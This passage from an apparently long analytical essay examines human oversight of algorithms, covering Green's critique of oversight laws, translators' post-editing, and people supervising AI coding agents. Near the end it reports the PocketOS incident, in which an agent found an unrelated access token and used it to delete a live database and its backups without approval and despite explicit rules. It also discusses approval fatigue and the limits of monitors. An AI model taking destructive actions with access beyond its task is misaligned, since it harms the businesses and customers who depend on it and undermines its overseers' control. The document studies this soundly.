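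| Friction | Slows decisions down | A reviewer approves 50 cases in ten seconds |

The other roles include keeping a system running when it fails, helping users deal with the system and preserving a job. Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that a person and a machine together will combine the strengths of both, an assumption they see behind lists like the one Fitts's team drew up in 1951. A combined system has its own ways of failing, such as a clumsy handover.

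The roles can conflict. A reviewer who listens to each claimant at length respects their dignity and adds friction, but may let a sympathetic story override a correct result. Friction is easy to underrate because it leaves no trace in the decisions. The cost of a proper review once protected Cigna's patients from refusals of cheap tests, even though no doctor had corrected anything. A study that compared only reviewers' accuracy would have missed this protection.

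### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) makes the most thorough case against such laws in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of American risk assessment, including Allegheny County's child-welfare tool.

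He found three approaches. The weakest restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. The second stresses that officials must keep their discretion, as Canada does by requiring a person to make the final decision in high-risk federal cases. The most demanding calls for human involvement to be "meaningful", a word that Washington State uses in its law on facial recognition.

Green argues that all three assume people can do what the rules require, and that lawmakers haven't tested this assumption. The documents rarely cite evidence about how people work with algorithms, and when they do, it is usually to express reservations. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions in these policies.

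Green's second objection follows from the first. An agency that wants to use an algorithm critics consider inaccurate or unjust can promise that an official will make the final decision. The promise makes the algorithm look acceptable although nobody has fixed it. If harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green therefore thinks an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it removes the pressure to ask whether the agency should be using the algorithm at all.

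He proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, under which governments could still use algorithms and human oversight. First, an agency must justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm. It may not use one that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or isn't trustworthy, even with a human reviewer. It must also have evidence that its form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. Second, it must publish the justification and obtain public review and approval before using the algorithm.

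### Who has to prove what

Overseers sometimes do better than Green's summary suggests. In Allegheny County, whose tool is in Green's survey, hotline staff partly compensated for faulty scores. Green's proposal would allow such oversight if the county had first shown that it worked, so the disagreement is mainly about who should bear the burden of proof.

By placing the burden of proof on the agency, Green's rule could keep a poor human process in place while a better automated one waits for approval, because nobody requires the agency to prove that its unaided staff decide well. Green himself cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. But Michigan's false fraud accusations show the harm that can follow when an agency doesn't wait. A reasonable compromise might be to require more proof where a wrong decision is hard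 to reverse.

Proving that oversight works also takes a lot of time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist would have revealed few problems with the reviewers at Cigna, who were qualified doctors with the authority to approve a claim. In an experiment, a tester would have to plant roughly 90 errors to measure a correction rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Measuring a false override rate of about 2% to within one point would take about 750 correct cases. At five minutes a case, reviewing both sets would take 70 hours. A national agency could easily spread this work over its staff, but a small firm with one recruiter could not.

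In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux accepts that individual overseers are fallible but draws a different conclusion from Green's. Democracies don't rely on the virtue of officials either, and use elections, courts and divided powers to limit the damage officials can do. Laux wants similar arrangements for overseers, who should have to justify their decisions, make some of them collectively, serve limited terms and answer to someone who can review what they did. He also distinguishes oversight that is required for a decision to be made from oversight that corrects a decision already made, because each needs different safeguards. Limited terms would address a weakness in Green's scheme, since evidence that a group of reviewers works well may be out of date once they have used the software for five years.

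Laux's arrangements can fail in the same way as the overseers themselves. Three people who defer to the same score are no better than one, and an appeal to a second reviewer didn't help Cigna's patient. But the arrangements would still produce records that an outsider could examine.

Another objection is that Green gives accuracy too much weight. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that an algorithm treats a person as one of a group of similar cases, whereas individual justice can require someone to consider what is different about that person's case. On that view, a claimant has a reason to want a human decision even if it is no more likely to be right. Green discusses this argument with some sympathy, and it is a good reason not to judge oversight by error rates alone. But it doesn't support the practices he criticizes, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim hasn't considered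 the individual any more than the software has.

From 2 December 2027, EU law will require something like the first half of Green's first stage. Certain deployers, including public bodies, will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and describe in the assessment how they will carry out human oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, but they will not have to provide evidence that the oversight works or get the public's approval.

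## Translators who correct machine output

EU law does not treat most translation as high-risk, so customers decide whether to pay a person to check it. Kasparov used online translation as his example of people making up for a machine's faults. In this work, now called post-editing, a translator checks a machine's draft against the original and corrects it.

Language companies in China deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks with no human work and post-edit about 40%, according to an industry report quoted in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). Most machine translation worldwide is never checked. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). At 800 words an hour, checking them all would take nearly eight million full-time workers.

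### What a post-editor does

Light post-editing corrects whatever would mislead or confuse a reader and leaves clumsy style alone. Full post-editing aims for a text that reads as if someone had written it in the target language. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of post-edited texts, instructed its translators to do full post-editing. They had to get terminology, grammar and tone right, but also keep as much of the machine's wording as possible.

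Researchers measure the effort of correcting a draft by timing the work, counting keystrokes, and recording pauses and eye movements to see where the translator stopped to think. They often summarize the effort with the edit rate, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the finished version divided by the number of words in the finished version.

The edit rate can be a poor measure of a translator's work. In *QE4PE*, an experiment on post-editing, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) deleted the Dutch word for "no" from a sentence reporting that a medical study had found no significant differences. Restoring it is one change in about twelve words, an edit rate of 8%, but it reverses the reported finding. The translator has to read the whole sentence in both languages to notice the error, and would have to read just as carefully if there were none.

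*DivEMT* (2022) found that automatic quality scores also matched post-editing effort poorly, and *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) found that a better-scoring system could even lead to longer reviews. An agency that bases its discount on such a score may pay for less work than the job requires.

### Paying by the word, the hour or the change

Agencies can pay for post-editing by the word, by the hour or by edit distance, which measures how much of the draft the translator changed. Paying by the word rewards speed and so discourages careful checking. Paying by edit distance encourages false overrides, because translators earn nothing for confirming that a sentence was right but earn money for changing it unnecessarily. An hourly rate avoids both problems, but the customer can't easily tell a careful translator from a slow one.

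Petr Čermoch, who subtitles English-language television in Czech, said in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* that one big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator interviewed for the article said that agencies in her field had cut word rates by about half. In China, rates for written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less, and checking AI drafts pays even less, according to 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026). The older Chinese figure was for high-end work, so the comparison probably exaggerates the fall.

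A lower rate per word doesn't necessarily mean a lower income, because a good draft saves time. The table shows a hypothetical translator whose rate per word halves.

| Work | Rate per word | Words per hour | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 8p | 400 | £32 |
| Post-editing a poor draft | 4p | 500 | £20 |
| Post-editing an average draft | 4p | 800 | £32 |
| Post-editing a good draft | 4p | 1,100 | £44 |

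A translator who corrects machine output at half her usual rate must work twice as fast to earn the same per hour. Čermoch would have to work more than three times as fast. The translator on half rate could also earn £44 an hour on a poor draft by not reading it properly.

Even if her hourly earnings stay the same, her annual income depends on how much work she gets. If she used to translate 500,000 words a year, she earned £40,000 for 1,250 hours of work. She now earns £20,000 for the same number of words, which take her 625 hours. To earn what she did before, she needs twice as many words, and so does every other translator.

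Translators complain about the strain as well as the money. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough checking means studying both texts at once and is two or three times harder than translating. Another said she had to rush to protect her hourly income while still catching every error.

Surveys show that such worries are common. In a 2024 survey cited by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, more than 75% of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their incomes. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) cites a Society of Authors survey in which 36% of translators said they had already lost work to AI. Neither figure measures changes in hours or hourly incomes, so we can't tell from them which row of the table is typical. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*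 (2025) describes translators' dislike of post-editing and the poorly paid jobs that online platforms impose on them, but calls the reports of translators leaving the industry anecdotal.

### Errors in fluent text

Experts quoted by Colliander warn that the more natural a machine's output sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. Sarti and colleagues provide some evidence of how many of these errors professionals miss. They planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing "no", in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. They then had 24 translators edit the drafts, with 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch.

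The six translators who worked without any aid fixed 44% of the planted errors. All six removed a phrase that didn't belong, three restored the missing "no", one corrected the swapped numbers, and none noticed certain wrong acronyms. The other 18, who saw highlights on words that might be wrong, fixed 60% to 63%. One kind of highlighting marked every planted error, but the translators who used it still left 40% uncorrected. Most of the 18 said afterwards that the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

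The translators clearly improved the drafts, though. In a sample of the texts, unaided editing reduced the average number of major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. Highlights were less helpful here than with the planted errors. In three of the four groups that used software-generated highlights, more major errors remained than after unaided editing. Each group had three translators, so this may only reflect differences between individuals.

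Faster translators improved the text about as much as slower ones did, which is somewhat reassuring about rushed work. But the experiment didn't test what translators do when their pay per word is halved and they have to hurry to protect their income.

It also didn't test whether fluency caused the misses, since it didn't compare them with errors in clumsy sentences. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that post-editors made fewer changes to human translations than to machine ones, and suggested that unfamiliar machine phrasing may make errors stand out. If so, errors should become harder to spot as machines write more like people.

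However, *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised texts, found that translators produced worse final versions when the machine's draft was worse. Judges rated the versions by specialists in natural language processing higher on average than the translators'. Subject knowledge may matter more than translation skill when the remaining errors are mostly in terminology.

By the formula in the first section, a translator who catches 44% of the errors in a draft where 98% of the sentences are right will do more harm than good if they spoil more than about 0.9% of the correct sentences. In the 2021 study of post-editing performance, reviewers changed one system's unedited output less than they changed some translations that a post-editor had already corrected.

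The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are increasingly satisfied with the machine's output. They may be right to drop it, but a customer who can't read the target language has little way of judging the translation.

### How many translators there are

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that AI had almost matched human translators nearly a decade ago, but that their employment had remained "more or less stable" and was likely to stay so. He argued that this is partly because there is no limit to how much people can translate, or into how many languages.

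A study summarised in VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) seems to contradict him. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse in areas where more people adopted the app. To check that adoption was the cause, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects adoption but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where it shouldn't appear. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without this effect.

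Both claims can be true, because Narayanan is talking about how many translators there are and Frey about how many there would have been without machine translation. The second number is harder to establish. Translators usually receive and deliver their work electronically, so one in Denver can lose a client in Boston who switches to the app, and the app's popularity in Denver is only a rough measure of the competition she faces. It is probably a better measure for interpreters, whom the study also counts, because they translate speech and often have to be in the room.

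The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives newer official figures for the United States. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reported the Bureau's estimates for 2016 and 2023 in separate articles. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* counts people rather than jobs.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics and Slator | Jobs, including self-employment | 68,200 in 2016, 78,300 in 2023, 73,900 in 2025 |
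| Data USA | People in the occupation | 82,800 in 2023, 82,700 in 2024 |
| Financial Times | Employees, as a share of all US employment | Almost 20% below its peak |
| Financial Times, from the Online Labour Index | New translation projects advertised online | Almost 50% lower two years after ChatGPT's launch |

The Bureau's total has been fairly "stable" since 2016, but it fell by almost 6% in the last two years of the series. The Bureau classed 32% of these workers as self-employed in 2023 and 28% in 2025. These shares imply that the number of self-employed workers fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. The shares are rounded and the two editions may not be fully comparable, but nearly all of the loss seems to have been among the self-employed, who include the freelancers that agencies hire for post-editing.

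The top three rows also combine translators with interpreters. The Bureau expects demand for sign-language interpreters to grow as more people use video relay services, so growth in interpreting could hide a decline in written translation.

Evidence from freelance platforms isolates translation better. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* found that translation jobs on one large platform fell considerably after Google introduced its neural translation system, and that standardised work fell more than creative work. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes research in which freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT appeared. But these platforms are only part of the market, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that other studies question whether generative AI caused the declines in occupations exposed to it.

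The Bureau has lowered its forecasts of job growth. It once expected 18% growth between 2016 and 2026, to 80,300 jobs. By 2024 it was forecasting about 4% over a decade, according to Michigan Public (2024), and it now forecasts 2% by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. The current forecast is still for growth, so Narayanan describes it correctly, but the 18% forecast was much too optimistic.

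Pay figures seem to conflict as well. The Financial Times finds that typical wages for translators are now below the average for the whole economy, while the Bureau gives medians of $60,170 for interpreters and translators and $50,980 for all workers. The newspaper may have compared translators with the mean, which high earners pull up. The Bureau's figures also show translators' relative pay falling, from about 25% above the median for all workers in 2016 to 18% above it in 2025. Its wage data exclude the self-employed, so they leave out most of the cuts in freelance rates.

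According to 樊, the industry report puts the number of people counted as translators in China at about 6.87 million, which is more than 90 times the American total and growing by 0.9% a year. Many of them presumably translate as only part of their job. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation.

### When correcting a machine is good work

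Even if post-editing employed as many people as translation once did, it might be a worse job. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful. Roughly, a person achieves something by producing a valuable result through their own effort and ability. When a machine does most of the work, the person can still have a job, and the result may even be better, but they can claim less of it as their own accomplishment. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap and see it as the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it is unclear whom to blame.

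A post-editor may lose credit for a translation but still be blamed for its errors. Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 translators in early 2026. One, who translates legal documents, compared using AI tools to having a pot on the stove ("You can't turn your back to it") and said that translators are ultimately responsible for whatever they deliver with these tools.

People can supervise a machine without creating an achievement gap. Cramton and Stephen's victory in freestyle chess was plainly their own achievement, because they directed the engines and sometimes overruled them. A post-editor, by contrast, gets a finished draft and instructions to keep as much of it as possible.

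Philosophers who write about meaningful work usually also look for things such as the use of skill, some autonomy, a worthwhile purpose and recognition. Post-editing takes skill, if Rawson is right about how hard it is. But it makes less use of the skill that many translators value most, finding a way to say something in another language. Čermoch said of subtitling that post-editing "loses all the parts that I love about it".

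Translators with more bargaining power have more autonomy. Some of the translators in Chechelnitsky's study had long careers and could refuse work that didn't meet their standards, while others could use only the tools their agencies allowed. The work still has a purpose, because readers need an accurate text, but a translator who has to hurry may not feel that they are serving those readers well. Recognition is harder to get when the customer doesn't know who did the work. One in-house translator said their company can't ask its agencies to keep using the same good freelancer, because it doesn't know who the freelancers are.

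The opposing view is that machines take over the dull parts of a job and leave people the interesting ones. Some translators' accounts support this. Many of those who worked for Sarti and colleagues thought machine translation was good for repetitive work, and one said that post-editing freed them to concentrate on the cultural and creative aspects. Several of Chechelnitsky's translators liked using AI to look up vocabulary and cultural background. Anna, who runs a medical translation company in China, told 虎嗅网 that AI makes her more efficient. Her company still earns a steady income.

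These translators use the machine for tasks they are happy to give up. Čermoch's agency made that choice for him and gave the machine the part of the work he enjoyed. Pay complicates the comparison, because agencies usually introduced post-editing and lower rates together, and some translators might mind the work less at a better rate. But Čermoch's complaint about boredom suggests that higher pay wouldn't remove every objection.

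Job quality also affects who checks machine output. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and less skilled people are taking their place. Beginners in China used to learn on simple, cheap jobs, but 虎嗅网 describes customers who now choose only translators with years of experience, which newcomers cannot gain. Agencies may eventually struggle to find people who can catch the remaining errors.

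One alternative is for the person to translate and the machine to check. *Beyond Human-Only* found that automatic post-editing also reduced errors, whatever the quality of the initial translation, and that people and machines had complementary strengths as editors. The translator would keep the creative work, the practice and most of the credit. But the agency would again have to pay someone to write every sentence, the cost it introduced post-editing to avoid.

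## Programmers and office workers who supervise AI agents

A programmer who supervises an AI agent may have to judge a plan, dozens of commands and several thousand words of output in an afternoon, whereas a translator who post-edits gets one finished draft at a time. Some of the agent's commands can also do damage before the programmer has read anything.

### The job in late 2026

The programmer describes a task, such as adding a refund button to a shop's website. The agent reads the existing code, proposes a plan, edits files and runs commands. She writes standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session, such as to leave the payments database alone. She approves or refuses some of its actions, reads the results, and writes automated tests that run whenever the code changes.

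Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified each meaningful decision in the transcripts as the person's or the agent's. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A typical session had about four exchanges, and in each one the agent took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words on average. That adds up to nearly 10,000 words per session, which would take about 40 minutes to read.

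Users who knew the subject did better. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and more expert users. Verified success means that the model rated the session successful and found hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, and other users 5% to 7%. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert here even if she has never programmed. These results therefore favour the domain expert over Kasparov's specialist in the machine.

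However, Claude rated each person's expertise from the same transcript, partly by noting who corrected whom, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also didn't know whether anyone used the code afterwards.

Cramton and Stephen only had to know how their engines played chess, but an expert on an AI agent would also have had to keep up with changes in the work. Over the seven months that Anthropic studied, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Someone who had learned what mistakes the agent makes when fixing code would have needed to learn what mistakes it makes in reports and analyses.

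### Attention runs out first

Anthropic's own staff probably supervise more agents than almost anyone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The report identifies human attention as the bottleneck and says employees respond with "meta-work", such as building tools to see what the agents are doing and monitoring their progress. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%.

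Accounts of the report differ on how long the agents wait for people. The Korean summary says that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for human input, so an agent would work for about 12 minutes of each hour. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for people, which could be true even if the delays were short. The Korean version is more likely to be right, because *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also says that the agents wait for longer than they work.

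Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent does little harm, while a person hurrying to keep six of them busy may approve something she would otherwise have questioned. If agents already spend most of their time waiting for her, starting a seventh mainly makes the queue longer.

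The evidence on quality is fairly reassuring. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters produced much more code, and the agents' code was deleted or reversed no more often than human-written code. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The measure also misses faults that nobody has noticed, and weak supervision would leave more of these.

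### The "botsitting" survey

News reports in 2026 said that office workers spend more than six hours a week "botsitting", or looking after AI. The figure comes from *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey of 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. The Work AI Institute published the report. According to Robinson (2026), in *Brit workers waste nearly six hours a week 'botsitting'*, the institute is the research arm of Glean, which sells workplace AI.

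Workers spent an average of 2.3 hours giving the AI background information, 2.2 reviewing its output, 1.7 working out what had gone wrong and 0.2 on other things, such as cleaning up after colleagues, for a total of 6.4 hours. Giving background information is preparation rather than oversight, so supervision in the usual sense took about four hours.

Respondents also estimated that automation saved them 11 hours a week, yet only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better because of AI. If they forgot to subtract the botsitting, the real saving would be nearer four and a half hours. That figure is rough, because respondents guessed both the hours saved and the hours spent botsitting from memory. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, told the Miami Herald, in *AI is cutting hours of office work*, that most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools.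 Newport, in *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*, relays a similar explanation from Hinds, that workers leave out the time they spend waiting for agents.

In the survey, 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", which Hinds and colleagues define as passing on AI work that one hasn't checked, doesn't fully understand or couldn't defend. But the behaviour they list also includes using unapproved software and blaming AI for one's own mistakes, neither of which means the work went unchecked. Two narrower answers are more informative, with 41% saying they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain if asked and 12% saying they knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong.

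Hinds and colleagues mostly treat botsitting as drudgery that better-connected AI would remove, a conclusion that suits Glean. But people who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who saw little benefit. Some of that time must be the checking that makes the output usable. The survey took place in December 2025 and January 2026, so it largely predates the agents that office workers use now, and its sample over-represented senior staff and technology companies. It is decent evidence that looking after AI takes people a lot of time, but the figure of 6.4 hours is only a rough estimate.

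Employers seem to be adjusting gradually. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and often said the most valuable uses involved reorganising people's roles. The sample may miss dissatisfied companies that had stopped using Claude.

Reorganising roles can make it unclear who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, calculates what the employee is entitled to, suggests dates and files the request. If it gets the policy wrong, the personnel department, the IT department, the compliance team or whoever runs the leave process could be responsible. Aquino also cites research in which managers were less likely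 to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

### Approving without reading

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

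Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate on its own shows no more than the Spanish police's 95% acceptance rate did. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they don't agree to everything. Users know better than anyone whether a plan matches what they want, while a command is often a line of technical text in the middle of a job that seems to be going well.

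Anthropic then tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. Separately, Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a model that classifies each action as safe or risky. The article gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures can be calculated from these.

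| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The shepherd prediction depends on people catching what the machine misses. Testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

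The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and some would presumably care more about a command that could delete their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, because agents that don't stop to ask get more done. The article gives no false override rate for the check. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, but the article doesn't say how many were mistaken.

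A comparison from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users had chosen which mode to use, and a model graded the sessions.

Testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from this kind of fatigue that asking a person about more actions can make the system less safe. The paper relies on modelling rather than experiments with people, but Anthropic's two rates illustrate the effect. Suppose a session contains 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and the agent asks about all of them. If the person catches 17% of dangerous actions in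 the first half and 5% in the second, the chance of stopping the dangerous one is 11%. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest actions, and these include the dangerous one 90% of the time, the chance is about 15%, which is higher but still low. Asking less often is better here as long as the selection includes the dangerous action at least 65% of the time.

Many users had already stopped answering the agent's requests for approval. An earlier Anthropic study, which The Decoder reported, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from being in the loop, where they approved actions, to being on the loop, where they monitored the agent and could step in. The interruptions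 suggest that at least some of them were still watching. This approach is sensible if mistakes unfold slowly enough for someone to interrupt them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*), an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, saw it happen at his computer and told Aquino that the deletion took nine seconds.

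Crane had given the agent, a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent had a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Deletion required an access token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. The token allowed every operation on the account, including deletion. The volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, and the agent deleted the live one. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Rental companies lost their reservations and new customer records.

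Nobody had approved the deletion, because no step in the process required approval. Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's standing instructions, but they didn't prevent it. A person on the loop can't do much in nine seconds, and Crane only understood what had happened when customers began to text him.

Crane complained that there was no confirmation request, which would be the obvious remedy. But a request showing only the volume's name would have looked like a harmless operation on test data, and he might well have approved it, given how Anthropic's testers handled plainly dangerous commands.

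Other changes would have helped more. A token limited to the staging environment would have made the deletion impossible, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it a minor problem. Railway recovered the data within days. Tom's Hardware quotes its admission that a deletion command sent by software had run immediately, "with no way to undo it". Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours in other cases and extended this to commands from software. The delay gives a supervisor two days to intervene instead of nine seconds, and the supervisor only has to notice that the data is missing, which customers will usually report.

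### Whether supervision wears out the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents and add some points specific to agents.

The argument starts with the user, who wants her own task finished but is also supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, so each request for approval interrupts her work. She also has a large volume of material to review, including the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other programs. Much of this is long, technical and scattered across components that can change or disappear. It may be impossible to find out even why the agent abandoned its first plan. The agent's own explanation isn't a reliable substitute, since it can differ from what led to the action. *Risks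 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents produce more than people can review "oversight saturation", and warns that this can continue unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Over time, the developers also stop doing the work that taught them to recognise a bad plan.

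Companies often train and evaluate agents on user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

The decline within a session is well supported by older research on vigilance and by Anthropic's testers. The claim about lasting loss of skill is weaker, because much of the evidence comes from self-reports and from studies of other tasks, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it more than beginners do, which is hard to reconcile with a steady loss of judgement, although people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions aren't typical.

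Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people supervising an agent must authorise actions partway through a multi-step plan. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people rarely read them closely and may anchor on them. However, several of their own remedies are better tools, so they concede quite a lot on this point.

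There is better evidence about people who are still learning. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment for Anthropic with 52 mostly junior programmers. Everyone had to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and a random half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without help, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that could have been chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain concepts learned much more than those who had it write the code for them.

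Finding faults is the skill a supervisor of agents needs most. The experiment measured learning over a single short session, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up in a month. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window. When an agent does the whole task, its user has even less to learn from, unless she deliberately asks questions.

Beginners may also get fewer chances to learn. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, the junior share of the company's new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement than on technical expertise and implementation. Most people acquire that judgement by doing implementation work for a few years while a senior colleague corrects their mistakes. In an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic quoted one who missed this: "More junior people don't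 come to me with questions as often."

### Rationing the person's attention

If people can't read everything, somebody has to decide what they should read. There are four main approaches, which companies can combine.

| Approach | What it leaves for the person |
|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible or high-stakes acts | Deciding beforehand which acts count, then judging a few requests carefully |
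| Review of a sample | Examining some finished work closely and acting on the error rate |
| Automatic tests | Stating precisely what correct work looks like |
| A second model as first reviewer | Dealing with what it blocks and auditing what it lets through |

Mitchell and colleagues list the first approach as a remedy and call it "action gating". They suggest showing the supervisor several options instead of one to accept or reject, since a choice is harder to make by reflex. She is also more likely to read requests if they are rare. Any sensible list of actions that need approval would include deleting a live database, but the agent at PocketOS deleted one after running into a login problem, using a token its owner hadn't meant it to use. The hosting company, which carries out the deletion, therefore has to enforce the approval rule, because including it in the agent's instructions isn't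 enough.

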